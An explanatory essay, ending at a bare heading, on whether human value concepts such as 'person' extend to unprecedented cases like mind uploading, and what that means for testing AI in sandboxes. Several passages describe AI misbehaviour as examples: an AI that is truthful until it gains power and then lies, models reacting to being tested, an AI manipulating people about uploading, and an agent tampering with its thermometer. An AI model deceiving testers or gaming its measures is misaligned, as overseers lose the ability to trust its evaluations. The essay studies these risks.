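# Whether human values extend to situations unlike those an AI was trained and tested in

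## The question, and how it bears on testing

Value concepts, such as harm, person, consent and honesty, are the concepts people use to judge what is good, bad, owed or forbidden. People learn them from ordinary human life, in which everybody has one body and one stream of memory. An AI system learns them from written records of that life and from its developers' corrections during training. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether these concepts still yield answers in situations no human has met, such as a world with copied minds or a society run by machines. Even if they do, an AI might not be able to find those answers, or might not follow them.

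The disagreement matters in practice because developers test AI systems before release, often in a sandbox, a closed or simulated environment where mistakes do little harm. Good behaviour in a sandbox is evidence of good behaviour elsewhere only if what the system learned carries over and somebody can say what carrying over correctly would mean.

### Training, testing and distribution

A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. In training, developers run examples through it and adjust the settings to bring its output closer to what they want. Whatever the model has in place of a written definition of "harm" is a by-product of these adjustments, and developers cannot simply read it from the settings. In testing, they give the model examples it has not seen and grade the results.

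The examples come from a distribution, which is the statistical term for a range of situations together with how often each kind occurs. A new example from the same range is in distribution. One from outside that range is out of distribution, and patterns learned in training can fail on it. Suppose a program learns to pick ripe tomatoes from photographs of red varieties. Redness predicts ripeness perfectly in training and in every test on the same farm, but it is useless on a variety that ripens yellow. The machine-learning paper *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) states more formally that, on data from a distribution other than the training one, features that used to predict the answer may become irrelevant or misleading.

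On that definition, nearly any change counts, whether it is a new camera or a new kind of being. The situations at issue here differ in kind from anything in training or testing, but those differences also vary a good deal. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* sensibly objects that a two-way split into "in" and "out" is too coarse, because how well a system copes with a case depends on how far out it lies and in which respects.

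### Determinacy, comprehension and motivation

Suppose a dying man asks an AI to scan his brain, run a copy of his mind on a computer (called uploading), and let his body die. Would the AI be saving him, or helping him die and creating a stranger who has his memories? The AI's answer can go wrong in three ways.

Human values may not determine what an AI should do in an unfamiliar situation, no matter who is asked (the question of determinacy). If they do, the AI may still be unable to work out the answer (comprehension). It may also work out the answer and do something else (motivation), as a con man understands honesty but still deceives people.

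People often confuse these. The forum post *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) contends that humans can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they actually prefer, which they could not do ten years ago. Even if this is entirely true, it shows only that the computer can understand people, and the computer might still not act on what it understood. The claim also concerns preferences that people already have, and the dying man's relatives may not yet have any about whether the copy is their father.

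The three failures can look the same from outside. An AI that deletes the copy to free up memory may have met a case with no answer, misjudged a case that has one, or judged correctly and not cared. But the remedies differ. The first failure requires people to make a decision they have not yet made, the second requires giving the AI a better grasp of the concept, and the third requires giving it different goals. Determinacy can also be partial. Human values might settle firmly that nobody should drag the man to the scanner, but leave open whether what wakes up in the computer is him.

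### The argument from testing

With those distinctions in hand, the difficulty for testing goes in steps.

1. A test observes what an AI does in a finite sample of situations.
2. To extend the result to situations outside the sample, a tester needs a premise about what the AI learned.
3. The usual premise is that it learned the value concept itself. It avoided harm in the sandbox because it grasped what harm is and steers clear of it, so it will avoid harm elsewhere.
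4. That premise helps only where the concept has an answer. Where it has none, "correct behaviour" is undefined.
5. Nobody can grade a test of such a situation, and a good grade in the sandbox is no evidence of correct behaviour there, since there is no correct behaviour for it to be evidence of.

The first step is hardly in dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that one ordinary fault, an AI agent's reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use and so escape evaluation before release.

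Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats a test as a finite set of interactions that an evaluator can observe. He calls two hypotheses about an AI's values behaviourally equivalent under a test if they predict the same observations with the same probabilities. A test can verify a hypothesis only if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it. Passing a test therefore shows only that the AI fits a class of equivalent hypotheses, which may differ to any degree outside the tested range. His main theorem concerns models that react to signs of being tested (evaluation awareness), but the definitions do not depend on that. He adds that tests are still informative because they catch concrete failures and put bounds on behaviour within the range they cover.

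So there are two open questions: which of several possible rules the AI learned, and which of those rules is right. More testing may help answer the first by adding evidence, but by itself it doesn't help with the second, because the standard for judging the rules is incomplete.

### Sixty-four rules for "person"

An invented example shows how wide both gaps can be. Developers want an AI to treat persons as persons, and they test it in a sandbox whose inhabitants differ in three yes-or-no features: whether they are biological, were born, and have one continuous memory. The AI should count the villagers, who have all three features, as persons, but not the village's machines, which have none. It gets every case right.

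Three yes-or-no features make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. A rule for "person" assigns a yes or a no to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Only two combinations occur in the sandbox, so its tests fix the answer for those two. The answer for each of the other six can be yes or no, so 2^6 = 64 rules pass every test possible in this sandbox, however many times the tests are run.

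Now an uploaded mind arrives. It has the continuous memory, but it is not biological and was not born. Fix its answer at "yes" and five combinations are still free, which makes 2^5 = 32 rules. Fix it at "no" and there are another 32. A perfect score in the sandbox leaves the surviving rules split exactly in half. Five of the 64 are easy to put into words, and they disagree about other unfamiliar cases too:

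| A being is a person if it ... | Uploaded mind | Adult who has lost all earlier memory | Human grown in an artificial womb, never born |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| is biological | no | yes | yes |
| was born | no | yes | no |
| has one continuous memory | yes | no | yes |
| has all three features | no | no | no |
| has at least one of them | yes | yes | yes |

Widening the sandbox settles the cases added to it but not whether the upload is a person. If the AI is also told the answer for the adult with no memory, 32 rules remain, and 16 of them count the upload as a person. Adding the human from the artificial womb leaves 16 rules, 8 of which count the upload as a person. Even if the AI is shown every combination except the upload's, two rules remain, and only one of them counts the upload as a person.

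In *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of his machine-learning textbook (1997), Tom Mitchell points out that for every rule that fits the training examples, another fits them just as well and differs only in how it classifies the unseen case. His example is a program that learns on which days somebody enjoys a water sport. Six attributes of the weather give 96 possible days and 2^96 possible concepts, roughly 8 followed by 28 zeros. A learner that considers all of them would need to see every single example, as Vidal puts it in *Unbiased Learner*, a lecture slide on the same material. Mitchell concludes that a learner with no prior assumptions about the concept has no rational basis for judging anything new. He calls the assumptions a learner does bring its inductive bias.

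Every working learner has such a bias, and it can matter more than the data. Suppose the AI considers only rules that require a person to have every feature the rule lists. Seven rules then fit the sandbox, and only one of them (continuous memory alone) counts the upload as a person. If the AI instead considers only rules that require at least one of the listed features, seven rules again fit, but four of them count the upload as a person. The majority verdict changes even though the sandbox and the score are the same. Judging by similarity has the same problem, because the result depends on which features the developers used to describe the inhabitants. The upload shares one feature with the villagers and two with the machines, so it looks more like a machine, but it might look more like a villager if the developers had described the inhabitants by whether they recognise their children or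 keep their promises.

Real systems show something similar. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) found that standard training methods could produce many predictors with equally strong test scores that behaved very differently in deployment. Their examples included computer vision, medical imaging and genomics. The study measured these differences in narrow predictors, which are far from today's general models, and on problems with a right answer that somebody could eventually check.

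The most sweeping conclusion comes from the philosopher Marcus Arvan. Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion piece for Scientific American, compares two rules: tell humans the truth; and tell humans the truth until gaining power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie. Every observation before that date fits both. He adds that no safety test has examined an AI with real power over humanity, since none has had it, and that testers can only simulate such power and hope the result extends. From this he argues that nobody can ever reliably establish that a model is aligned with human values. (The date has passed, which disposes of that particular rule and of none of its variants with a later one.)

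The obvious objection is that all the evidence to date also fits a theory on which gravity stops next year, and nobody worries about that, because the simplest theory is the likely one. The forum post *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* includes this comparison and a reply to it, that simplicity may be a safe guide to nature but an unsafe one to what a language model has learned. The reply has some force, but it concerns which rules training tends to produce rather than how many rules fit the data, and experiments can provide evidence about the former. The number of rules that fit is not enough to support Arvan's conclusion. If it were, we could not trust bridges or colleagues either. It would also weaken the case for his own remedy, which is to keep AI in line by policing and incentives, as societies do with people, because relying on deterrence also means predicting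 future conduct from past conduct. The number of rules does show that a test score alone is not evidence of how a model will behave in untested situations. Extending the result to those situations also requires reasons to think that training favours one rule over its rivals.

A second difference from gravity matters more here. Whether a stone falls next year will decide between the theories of gravity, but no comparable event will decide whether the upload is a person. People also learned the word "person" in a world much like the sandbox, where the three features nearly always occur together. If 64 rules fit the AI's lessons, a great many also fit the lessons of the people who would grade it. Views on this subject differ over what, if anything, singles out one of those rules.

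### Uploading as the running case

Mind uploading is a useful case because it separates things that normally occur together and involves several value concepts at once. Peter McCluskey (2022), in *Blog post review*, used it to question Jacob Cannell's proposal to raise and test AI systems in simulated worlds (*Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, 2022). McCluskey supposes that training has produced an AI that loves anything it classifies as human, and that on every test that is easy to perform, it seems to distinguish humans from agents that humans don't value. He asks whether he could tell from this if the AI would help him upload his mind in the way he wants, without pressing him to do it before he is satisfied that the copy is faithful.

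The set-up assumes that the AI cares about humans, whatever it takes humans to be. It leaves open which beings the AI counts as human. The easy tests don't settle this, just as the village didn't, because they contain no beings with only some of the features that usually occur together in humans. An AI on the wrong side of the 32–32 split could sincerely love humans and still treat the upload as a piece of software. An AI on the other side might make the opposite mistake and think so highly of uploads that it hurries people into being scanned.

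McCluskey then qualifies this concession. An AI that acquires altruism as humans do may also acquire the human habit of displaying it. To that extent, it would be inclined to manipulate people into believing it was making the right choices about uploading, and outsiders would find it hard to predict whether it was. He worries that the result could be a multitude of beings that look like empowered humans but lack some key inner quality that is hard to observe from outside. He is "somewhat optimistic" that the problem has a solution, but admits he has no satisfactory account of one.

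His question also has an easier half and a harder half. The easier half is about not pressing a man who has doubts. This is a matter of consent, and people have long experience with pressure from salesmen and doctors. The harder half is whether a copy is faithful enough to be the same man, which nobody has any experience judging. An AI could handle the first half well and still have nothing to go on for the second.

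### Four views

Some people think human values give no settled answer in cases so far from familiar life, so there may be no fact about whether the upload is a person for an AI to get right or wrong. Others hold that value concepts do carry over, because an AI that learns from the human world comes to share the concepts as well as learning past verdicts. A third group thinks values can carry over only if the AI extends concepts to new cases in the particular way humans do, which developers would have to build in on purpose. A fourth view is that a safe AI need not extend human values very far, provided that it behaves acceptably in the situations it actually meets and leaves unprecedented choices to people. Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* is an introduction to this view.

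## The view that human values give no settled answer far from familiar life

On this view, the dying man's question has no answer for an AI to miss, because how people have used the concepts of person, death and survival doesn't settle what to say once a scanner separates body, memory and character. Philosophers of language made the oldest arguments for this view, and writers on AI and ethics have since added others, though not all of them drew so strong a conclusion.

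### Concepts with gaps

Friedrich Waismann gave the classic argument in his 1945 paper "Verifiability", which attacked the idea that a statement's meaning lies in the observations that would prove it true. Someone can check the statement that there is a cat next door by looking at the animal, stroking it and hearing it purr. But if it later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, he could call it either a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, and his earlier use of "cat" wouldn't settle which. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* lists two more of Waismann's examples, a friend who disappears and gold that turns out to be radioactive.

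Waismann called this feature of words open texture. Margalit's *Open Texture* summarises the argument that no set of rules can determine how an empirical term applies in every possible situation, because nobody can envisage all the situations.

Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already waver over small piles, and they could settle the matter by agreeing that forty grains make a heap. Nobody wavers over what counts as a cat, but "cat" still has open texture, which *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle* interprets as the mere possibility of vagueness. The paper holds that more accurate rules can remove vagueness but not open texture. Any new rule about cats would use further words, which have gaps of their own.

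If the gaps exist only because people lack foresight, a machine that could list far more situations might help people close them in advance. Ogleznev (2023), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, argues that lack of foresight is only part of the reason and that open texture belongs to the nature of a concept. If he is right, even a very long list of cases would not yield a complete definition.

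Waismann owed much of this to Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose drafts he had seen. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* recommends Wittgenstein's version as more precise, partly because Waismann doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a chair that vanishes when somebody goes to fetch it, and later reappears. We have no rule for whether to call such a thing a chair, and we have never needed one. He also remarks that weighing cheese to fix its price would lose its point if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason, so the practice depends on a fact about cheese that normally goes unstated.

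He had already applied this idea to persons in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students in 1933 and 1934. We talk of "the same person" as we do because appearance, memory and character nearly always go together. If they didn't, he thought, we could legitimately extend the word in several ways, each somewhat like the old use, and we would be free to choose among them. The 64 rules for "person" that fit the sandbox village also show that familiar cases can leave several uses open, but in that example one rule is correct, whereas Wittgenstein doubts that any one use would be.

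In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart extended open texture from words like "cat" and "chair" to legal rules, which are closer to questions of right and wrong. In his example, a rule forbids vehicles in a park, and a child brings an electric toy car. The people who made the rule were thinking of ordinary cars and wanted some peace. They had never weighed that peace against children's pleasure in such toys, so neither the rule's wording nor its purpose settles the case. Someone has to weigh the two now, and Hart treats this as a choice. If human values are like that, an AI trying to work out what people valued all along about uploads is looking for the result of a choice that nobody has made.

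### Quine, Wilkes and Parfit on strange cases

W. V. Quine applied this doubt to personal identity in a 1972 book review. So far, nobody has needed a word to distinguish a person from a copy of that person. Quine wrote that when we ask what is logically required for someone to be the same person in unprecedented circumstances, we suggest that words have some logical force beyond what our past needs gave them.

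Kathleen Wilkes develops this suspicion at book length in *Real People: Personal Identity without Thought Experiments* (1988). A good thought experiment in physics changes one thing and makes clear what stays the same. Philosophers who ask what we would say if people split in two like amoebae don't do this. Wilkes asks how often people would split, whether they could predict or prevent it, how marriage would work, and what would happen to universities that kept doubling in size. Our judgements about who is who depend on these background facts. Without them, she argues, it isn't even clear who the "we" in "what we would say" are.

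Wilkes's argument has less force against cases that actually occur. Real uploads would come with prices, laws and known failure rates, and people who lived among them could form opinions knowing these details. The argument does count against predicting those later opinions from our reactions today, which a developer would have to do to grade an AI on uploads before any exist.

Derek Parfit replied to Quine in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which relies heavily on strange cases. In the best known, a machine scans a traveller on Earth, destroys his body and builds an exact replica on Mars. Parfit grants that Quine's criticism might be justified if people had no reactions to such stories. But he argues that most people have strong beliefs about whether the traveller survives, and that these beliefs are about themselves, not about the word "person". The stories therefore show what people already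 care about when they care about staying alive.

Legal history gives Parfit some support. In 1899, Germany's highest court held that electricity was not a "thing" under the law on theft, so nobody could steal it. In 1921, the Dutch supreme court held that a dentist who had tampered with his meter had stolen electricity. The two courts gave opposite answers about much the same concept. Yet people's values can be more definite than the words for them. The German legislature made tapping electricity a crime in 1900, presumably because people could see that it was wrong without settling what to call it.

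But tapping a power line resembles ordinary theft in nearly everything that makes theft bad, since a company pays for what somebody else uses, whereas the replica on Mars has only some of the things people care about in survival. Parfit didn't think that having strong reactions to a case means it has an answer. He imagined a range of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of a man's cells, and with them his memories and character, until the result is a copy of somebody else. He argued that somewhere in the middle of the range, the question whether this is still the same man is empty, because someone who knew everything that had happened would have nothing further to find out. Most of us believe there must always be a yes or a no, and Parfit thought we were mistaken. So his reply to Quine establishes that strange cases are evidence of what people care about, but not that what they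 care about is consistent, or that different people care about the same things, which is a matter for surveys.

### An agent whose model of the world is replaced

The difficulty doesn't depend on language. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes it for an artificial agent with a precisely stated goal. The agent's model of its world, which de Blanc calls an ontology, consists of the world's possible states and how actions lead from one to another. The agent's goal is a utility function, which assigns each state a number for how desirable it is.

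Suppose an agent models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. Its model of the world has improved, but its goal may no longer refer to anything in that model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the agent can't plan until it resolves the crisis.

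Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal over the agent's own inputs, such as a thermometer reading, because these stay the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. The programmers care about the room, and an agent that cares only about the reading may tamper with the thermometer. He proposes to translate the goal instead:

1. Start with an old model, whose states have utilities, and a new model, whose states have none.
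2. Build a map from the new states to the old. For each new state, the map gives a probability for every old state, for example half for one and half for another.
3. Set the utility of each new state to the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by those probabilities. In symbols, if U is the old utility function and φ the map, the new one is U∘φ.
4. To find φ, build a second map from the old states to the new, and search for the pair of maps that best lets each model stand in for the other. To check a pair, translate a new state into the old model, let the old model predict the effect of an action, translate the prediction back, and compare it with what the new model predicts.
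5. Do the same in the other direction and for what the agent would sense. Add up the mismatches, using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions (Kullback–Leibler divergence), and keep the pair with the smallest total.

De Blanc tried this with an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. The agent can step left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best result of ten searches matched each end with the corresponding old end, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle position almost evenly between the old second and third (0.503 and 0.496). The right end therefore has utility 1 and every other position has utility 0, as one would hope.

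With a slightly different goal, the method has to choose between two descriptions of what the agent wanted. Suppose the agent had wanted the third of the four positions, which was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor, the third position is two steps from the left end, and the fourth is one step from the right end. De Blanc's map gives the fourth position a utility of 1 and the third a utility of 0.496. Yet nothing in the original goal favours one description over the other, because the agent never had to tell them apart.

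De Blanc admits that his method is ad hoc and limited. His searches ended in several different local optima, solutions that no small change improves but that may not be the best available. The method covers only models with finitely many states and fixed sensors and actions, and large models would take too much computing. Engineers might overcome some of these limits, but somebody must still decide what counts as a good match between states, and for a goal that involves people this is a moral decision. De Blanc's criterion compares states by what they lead to and what the agent would sense. Because a faithful upload talks and behaves as the man did, this criterion would presumably match it with "the man is alive". A criterion that also compared what things are made of might match it with "the man is dead and a computer is running".

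Most changes in people's picture of the world disrupt their values less than the word "crisis" suggests. People who learned that tables are mostly empty space kept using them as before. New physics has to account for the same observations as the old, such as thermometer readings, so it usually provides a way to translate between the two. A new description of familiar situations is therefore weak evidence that values stop giving settled answers. Uploading is a harder case because it adds situations that the old picture didn't include. De Blanc touches on this problem at the end of his paper, where he imagines an agent that has utilities for only some of the states in its model and must extend them to the rest, but he offers no method for doing so. Stuart Armstrong also holds that human values are formally underdefined in such futures, but he thinks people can still extend them.

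### Theories that agree until the extremes

Even when everybody can describe a situation, their values may support different judgments about it. The blogger Scott Alexander uses happiness as an example. In surveys, Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries rank highest when people report how much positive emotion they feel. A child learns the word "happy" from easy cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain. The two measures agree on these cases, as the three features of a person agreed in the sandbox village. Two people could agree about nearly everyone's happiness and never suspect that they had different concepts of it, until somebody asked them whether Finns are happier than Costa Ricans.

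Alexander thinks moral theories are related in the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who put rules first all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. But given unlimited power, a utilitarian might fill the universe with blissful drugged rats, while a believer might have everybody sing hymns forever. Alexander compares the theories to train lines that share a stretch of track and then diverge toward opposite ends of the map. The theories can also conflict within one person. Someone whose moral sense tells him to follow all the lines at once will find every destination beyond the junction repugnant.

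The statistical idea behind this view comes from *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014). Height helps in basketball, but the tallest players aren't the best, because strength and coordination matter too. Very few people are extremely tall, and they are likely to be about average in other respects. Many more are merely very tall, so a few of them will also be exceptionally strong and well coordinated.

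The relation is easy to state for two measures that are standardised, so that each has an average of zero and counts in standard deviations, and jointly normal, so that a scatter plot of them makes an elliptical cloud. If their correlation is r, and something stands at u on one measure, then its expected position on the other is

E[V | U = u] = r × u

and the shortfall is (1 − r) × u. At r = 0.9, something at u = 2 has an expected position of 1.8 on the other measure, a shortfall of 0.2. At u = 5 the expected position is 4.5 and the shortfall 0.5. With a weaker correlation of 0.5, Lewis's own example, something at 4 on one measure should stand at only 2 on the other. (He calls this figure R-square, but his arithmetic is right only for r.)

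Alexander notes that to a religious believer, a universe of euphoric nervous tissue is an abomination, not a close second. The elliptical cloud can't explain this, because in it the second measure still rises even as the gap widens, and 4.5 is much better than 1.8. If moral theories were related this way, a world that was superb by one theory would still be excellent by another, and there would be little to worry about.

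*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows one way the second measure can stop rising. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Let U = V + X, where U is the measure somebody selects on, V is what they want and X is an error independent of V. The result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

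Extreme values become rare very fast in a normal distribution. The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, from which the paper grew, points out that fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above average are at least five above. If V and X are both normally distributed, a very high total most likely combines a fairly high V with a fairly high X, so selecting for U still brings more of V. An error is heavy-tailed if its extremes become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. If X is heavy-tailed and V has a lighter tail, a very high total most likely combines an extreme X with a quite ordinary V. For example, two strangers whose heights add up to 13 feet are probably both tall, but if two strangers' fortunes add up to a billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all the money.

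Kwa and colleagues prove a theorem for each situation. If X has a slightly stricter kind of heavy tail and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the expected value of V, given that U is above a threshold, falls back to its overall average as the threshold rises, so in the limit selecting for high U does not raise V. If the tail of X is light enough and V has no upper limit, the expected value of V grows without bound.

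In ethics, V could be what is valuable under one theory, and X whatever else counts under a rival theory. Once minds can be copied, the number of minds is a plausible X. As long as raising a new person takes twenty years, people must live fairly well for a society to have a great deal of happiness in total. When a computer can copy a mind in seconds, the highest totals may come almost entirely from the number of minds, in which case they would have almost no value under a theory based on how well each mind lives.

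The theorems support only part of Alexander's claim. They show that pursuing one moral theory to the extreme can gain nothing by a rival theory's standard, whereas Alexander describes a believer in the rival theory who is horrified by the result. They also assume that error and value are independent. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that the relation between a measure and its target usually changes from one domain to another. Smiles are a good sign of happy people, for example, but not in a world where lifeless imitations of faces far outnumber real ones. This objection helps Alexander, because it means that two theories can agree in ordinary life and oppose each other elsewhere. However, nobody has measured moral theories on a common scale, so there is no r to put into the formula. The mathematics shows how agreement in ordinary life could fail at the extremes, but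 the evidence that it does fail has to come from what the theories recommend.

Disagreement between theories also doesn't prove that no answer exists, since one of them might be true. Alexander concedes this. His problem arises for people who think, as he does, that morality depends on our conception of it, and he tells anyone who believes in independent moral facts simply to do what is ethical. The view assumes that nothing beyond human practice and attitudes fixes the content of human values, and many philosophers reject that assumption. Rejecting it allows for a settled answer but makes that answer harder to grasp, because an AI that learned its ethics from human records would have to get right a fact that the records leave open.

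### Whether less is at stake at the edges

Human values may give no settled answer in some unfamiliar cases. Carlsmith, in an essay on how AIs should extend human concepts, argues that this may matter less than it seems, because cases often become less important as they become stranger. For example, someone who values life may wonder whether a self-replicating cellular automaton, a pattern on a grid that copies itself by simple rules, is alive. If there is no answer, they have less reason to be invested in it. If it is alive, the features that made it a doubtful case may also leave it with less of what they value in living things. Carlsmith adds that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time and carry on with their lives.

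He still accepts much of the view. He thinks there may often be no objectively correct way to extend a moral practice, and gives medical experiments on pigs as a possible example. People may still care that the practice is extended in a particular way, because that way is theirs. He also makes an exception for manipulation. Advanced AIs will be able to influence people in ways that people can't understand, so the concept of manipulation may be hardest to apply where a mistake could do permanent harm.

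Carlsmith's argument works when things matter less as they become less like familiar cases. The automaton has almost nothing of what people love in a living creature, but an upload might keep most of what the man's family loved in him, including his jokes and his memories of their childhood. Personhood also tends to work as a threshold, so a small difference in how people classify the upload makes an enormous difference to how they may treat it, including whether deleting it is killing or just housekeeping. One scan can also produce as many copies as there are computers to run them. Carlsmith's reply deals with many puzzles about edge cases, but I doubt it could calm a family divided over whether their father is still alive.

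### What the view implies for uploading

An AI that took this view should still find the answers to the factual parts of the dying man's question and tell him. These include whether he agrees freely, how often the scan fails and whether the copy will remember his wedding. But if human values leave open whether the copy is him, the AI shouldn't assure him that he will or won't wake up in the computer, because either assurance would present an open choice as a fact. He still has to decide, and hearing that "there is no fact of the matter" won't help him much. If the AI refused to scan him because nobody had proved that he would survive, it would be acting as if the copy were not him.

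The view would leave other people's choices only partly open. When every plausible way of extending the concepts leads to the same verdict, it doesn't matter which is right. A daughter who thinks the uploaded copy is her father and a son who thinks it is a keepsake can agree that the hospital mustn't erase it to save on electricity. The view is more believable about particular questions, such as whether the copy is the same man, than as a claim that human values give no answers about uploads at all.

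A tester could mark the AI down for pressing the man to agree or for lying about the failure rate, but she could grade its answer on identity only against a convention. Legislators could adopt one, as the Germans did for electricity, and tests could then check whether the AI follows it. The AI would be applying a decision that people had made, and another country might have decided differently. The same decision would not have to serve every purpose. For example, a court could let the copy keep the man's house but refuse to try it for his crimes.

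## The view that human values carry over because their concepts are shared

People who think values carry over expect an AI to learn "person" or "harm" from examples, much as a child who has met a few dogs can recognise most others. They argue that the structure of the world makes a few concepts far more useful than the rest, so capable learners will find roughly the same ones. A learner that studies human life will then find the concepts people use to judge it, and nobody would have to pick one of the 64 rules for "person" by hand.

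### Natural abstractions

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has developed this idea in the most detail. In Wentworth's account, abstracting means summarising the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it, and these summaries usually turn out to be small. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, but someone who wants to know whether it feels warm needs little more than its temperature. Wentworth calls such a summary a natural abstraction. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that most human concepts are summaries of this kind and that a wide range of minds will arrive at approximately the same ones. His essay *Alignment By Default* gives a practical reason to expect this of neural networks. No real system can keep track of every molecule, so one that predicts well must use such summaries.

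Still, two minds might predict equally well using different concepts. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a complicated neural network. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, something in Bob's network must correspond to Alice's "bias".

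They divide what both minds observe into two parts, X1 and X2, such as the first 500 rolls and the last 500. A latent is something a mind infers and doesn't observe directly, like the bias. They call a latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** To someone who knows Λ, X1 gives no further information about X2. In symbols, P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ). If you know the die's bias, the early rolls tell you nothing more about the late ones.
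- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. Any 500 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias.

If Alice's concept is natural and Bob's meets at least the mediation condition, then Bob's concept determines Alice's. This is because Bob's concept accounts for everything the two parts have in common, and that includes Alice's concept, since each part reveals it. If both concepts are natural, each determines the other, so they are the same concept.

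No weaker condition on Alice's concept would give this guarantee. Bob could memorise X1 and use that as his latent, or he could memorise X2. Alice can recover her concept from Bob's latent in both cases only if X1 and X2 each determine that concept.

Real cases meet the conditions only approximately. In a worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this. The second batch is nearly always enough to tell which side had the majority in the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits (a fair toss has 1 bit). The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left.

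The theorem gives conditions under which concepts translate, but it doesn't show that minds will form those concepts. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition for why they might. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how the parts are connected, which suits a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest summary that can be worked out from every part, which suits a system that mustn't depend on any single input.

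Some of the mathematics is new. The post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* claimed in August 2025 that wherever a looser kind of natural latent exists, a stricter kind does too. A step in the proof was invalid, and a note added a year later reports a new proof. A commenter on *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* describes one exact form of the claim that fails, though slightly relaxed forms survive. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* introduces Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which also addresses when a way of dividing the world into concepts is more than arbitrary. The theory includes an "objectivity theorem", and *Research directions in condensation* surveys the remaining work.

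### What the theorem guarantees about persons

In the sandbox village, the kind of inhabitant, villager or machine, is an exact natural latent for two features: being biological and having one continuous memory. Every villager has both features and every machine has neither, so either feature reveals the kind, and the kind determines both features. Alice may define a person by biology and Bob by memory, but their concepts translate perfectly into each other. This supports the view because learners with different histories can agree about villagers and machines without being trained to agree.

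Now suppose uploads arrive, with the memory but not the biology. The two features no longer always match, so no exact natural latent remains, though approximate ones do. If one inhabitant in a thousand is an upload and the rest are half villagers and half machines, knowing an inhabitant's memory leaves an average of about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about whether it is biological. Knowing whether it is biological leaves exactly as much uncertainty about its memory. Both concepts are therefore closer to being natural than the majority in the coin example, yet they classify every upload differently. A concept can be very nearly natural and still leave rare cases undecided, because rare cases add little to the average uncertainty.

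A defender could answer that nobody learns the concept "person" from only two features. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems in which part of the state stays fixed while the rest gets scrambled, so that the fixed part is roughly a natural latent between earlier and later times. The dying man's character is like that fixed part, because it shows in every letter he writes and every joke he tells, and a good scan would preserve it. The concept of his character would therefore apply unchanged to the copy. But his body has also lasted through his whole life, and the copy wouldn't have it. The theory provides both concepts but doesn't determine which one his family cares about.

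### Whether human values are natural abstractions

In forum discussions, Wentworth has put at least 85% probability on the inputs to human values, meaning the things in the world that people care about, being natural abstractions. He doesn't know whether human values themselves are, so he claims less than people often suppose. He thinks niceness and cooperation are better candidates, but he agrees with Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about AI, that they may be natural only where most of the minds around are human. He considers the question empirical and hopes researchers can settle it before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

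A reply to him compares human values to shapes. Any civilisation would have the concept of a sphere, but aliens would be unlikely to develop the concept of a human body's shape until they had to deal with humans, when they would soon learn it. Human values may be like the body's shape. If so, we couldn't expect every intelligent being to become kind, but an AI trained on human records is in the same position as aliens who have met humans.

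Even if an AI learns human concepts, it may learn several similar ones. Human records contain a lot about both what people value and what various groups say they value, and the second may be easier to learn. If developers reward answers that graders approve of, the concept "what people like to hear about honesty" could fit the rewards better than honesty does.

Others doubt that the concepts will match at all. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, basically rejects the hypothesis and expects AI concepts to be alien, at least where it matters. Another critic expects powerful AIs to come to share concepts with one another but not with us. That view is compatible with much of the reasoning about useful summaries, since an AI that predicts better than we do may find better summaries than ours.

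### Evidence from neural networks

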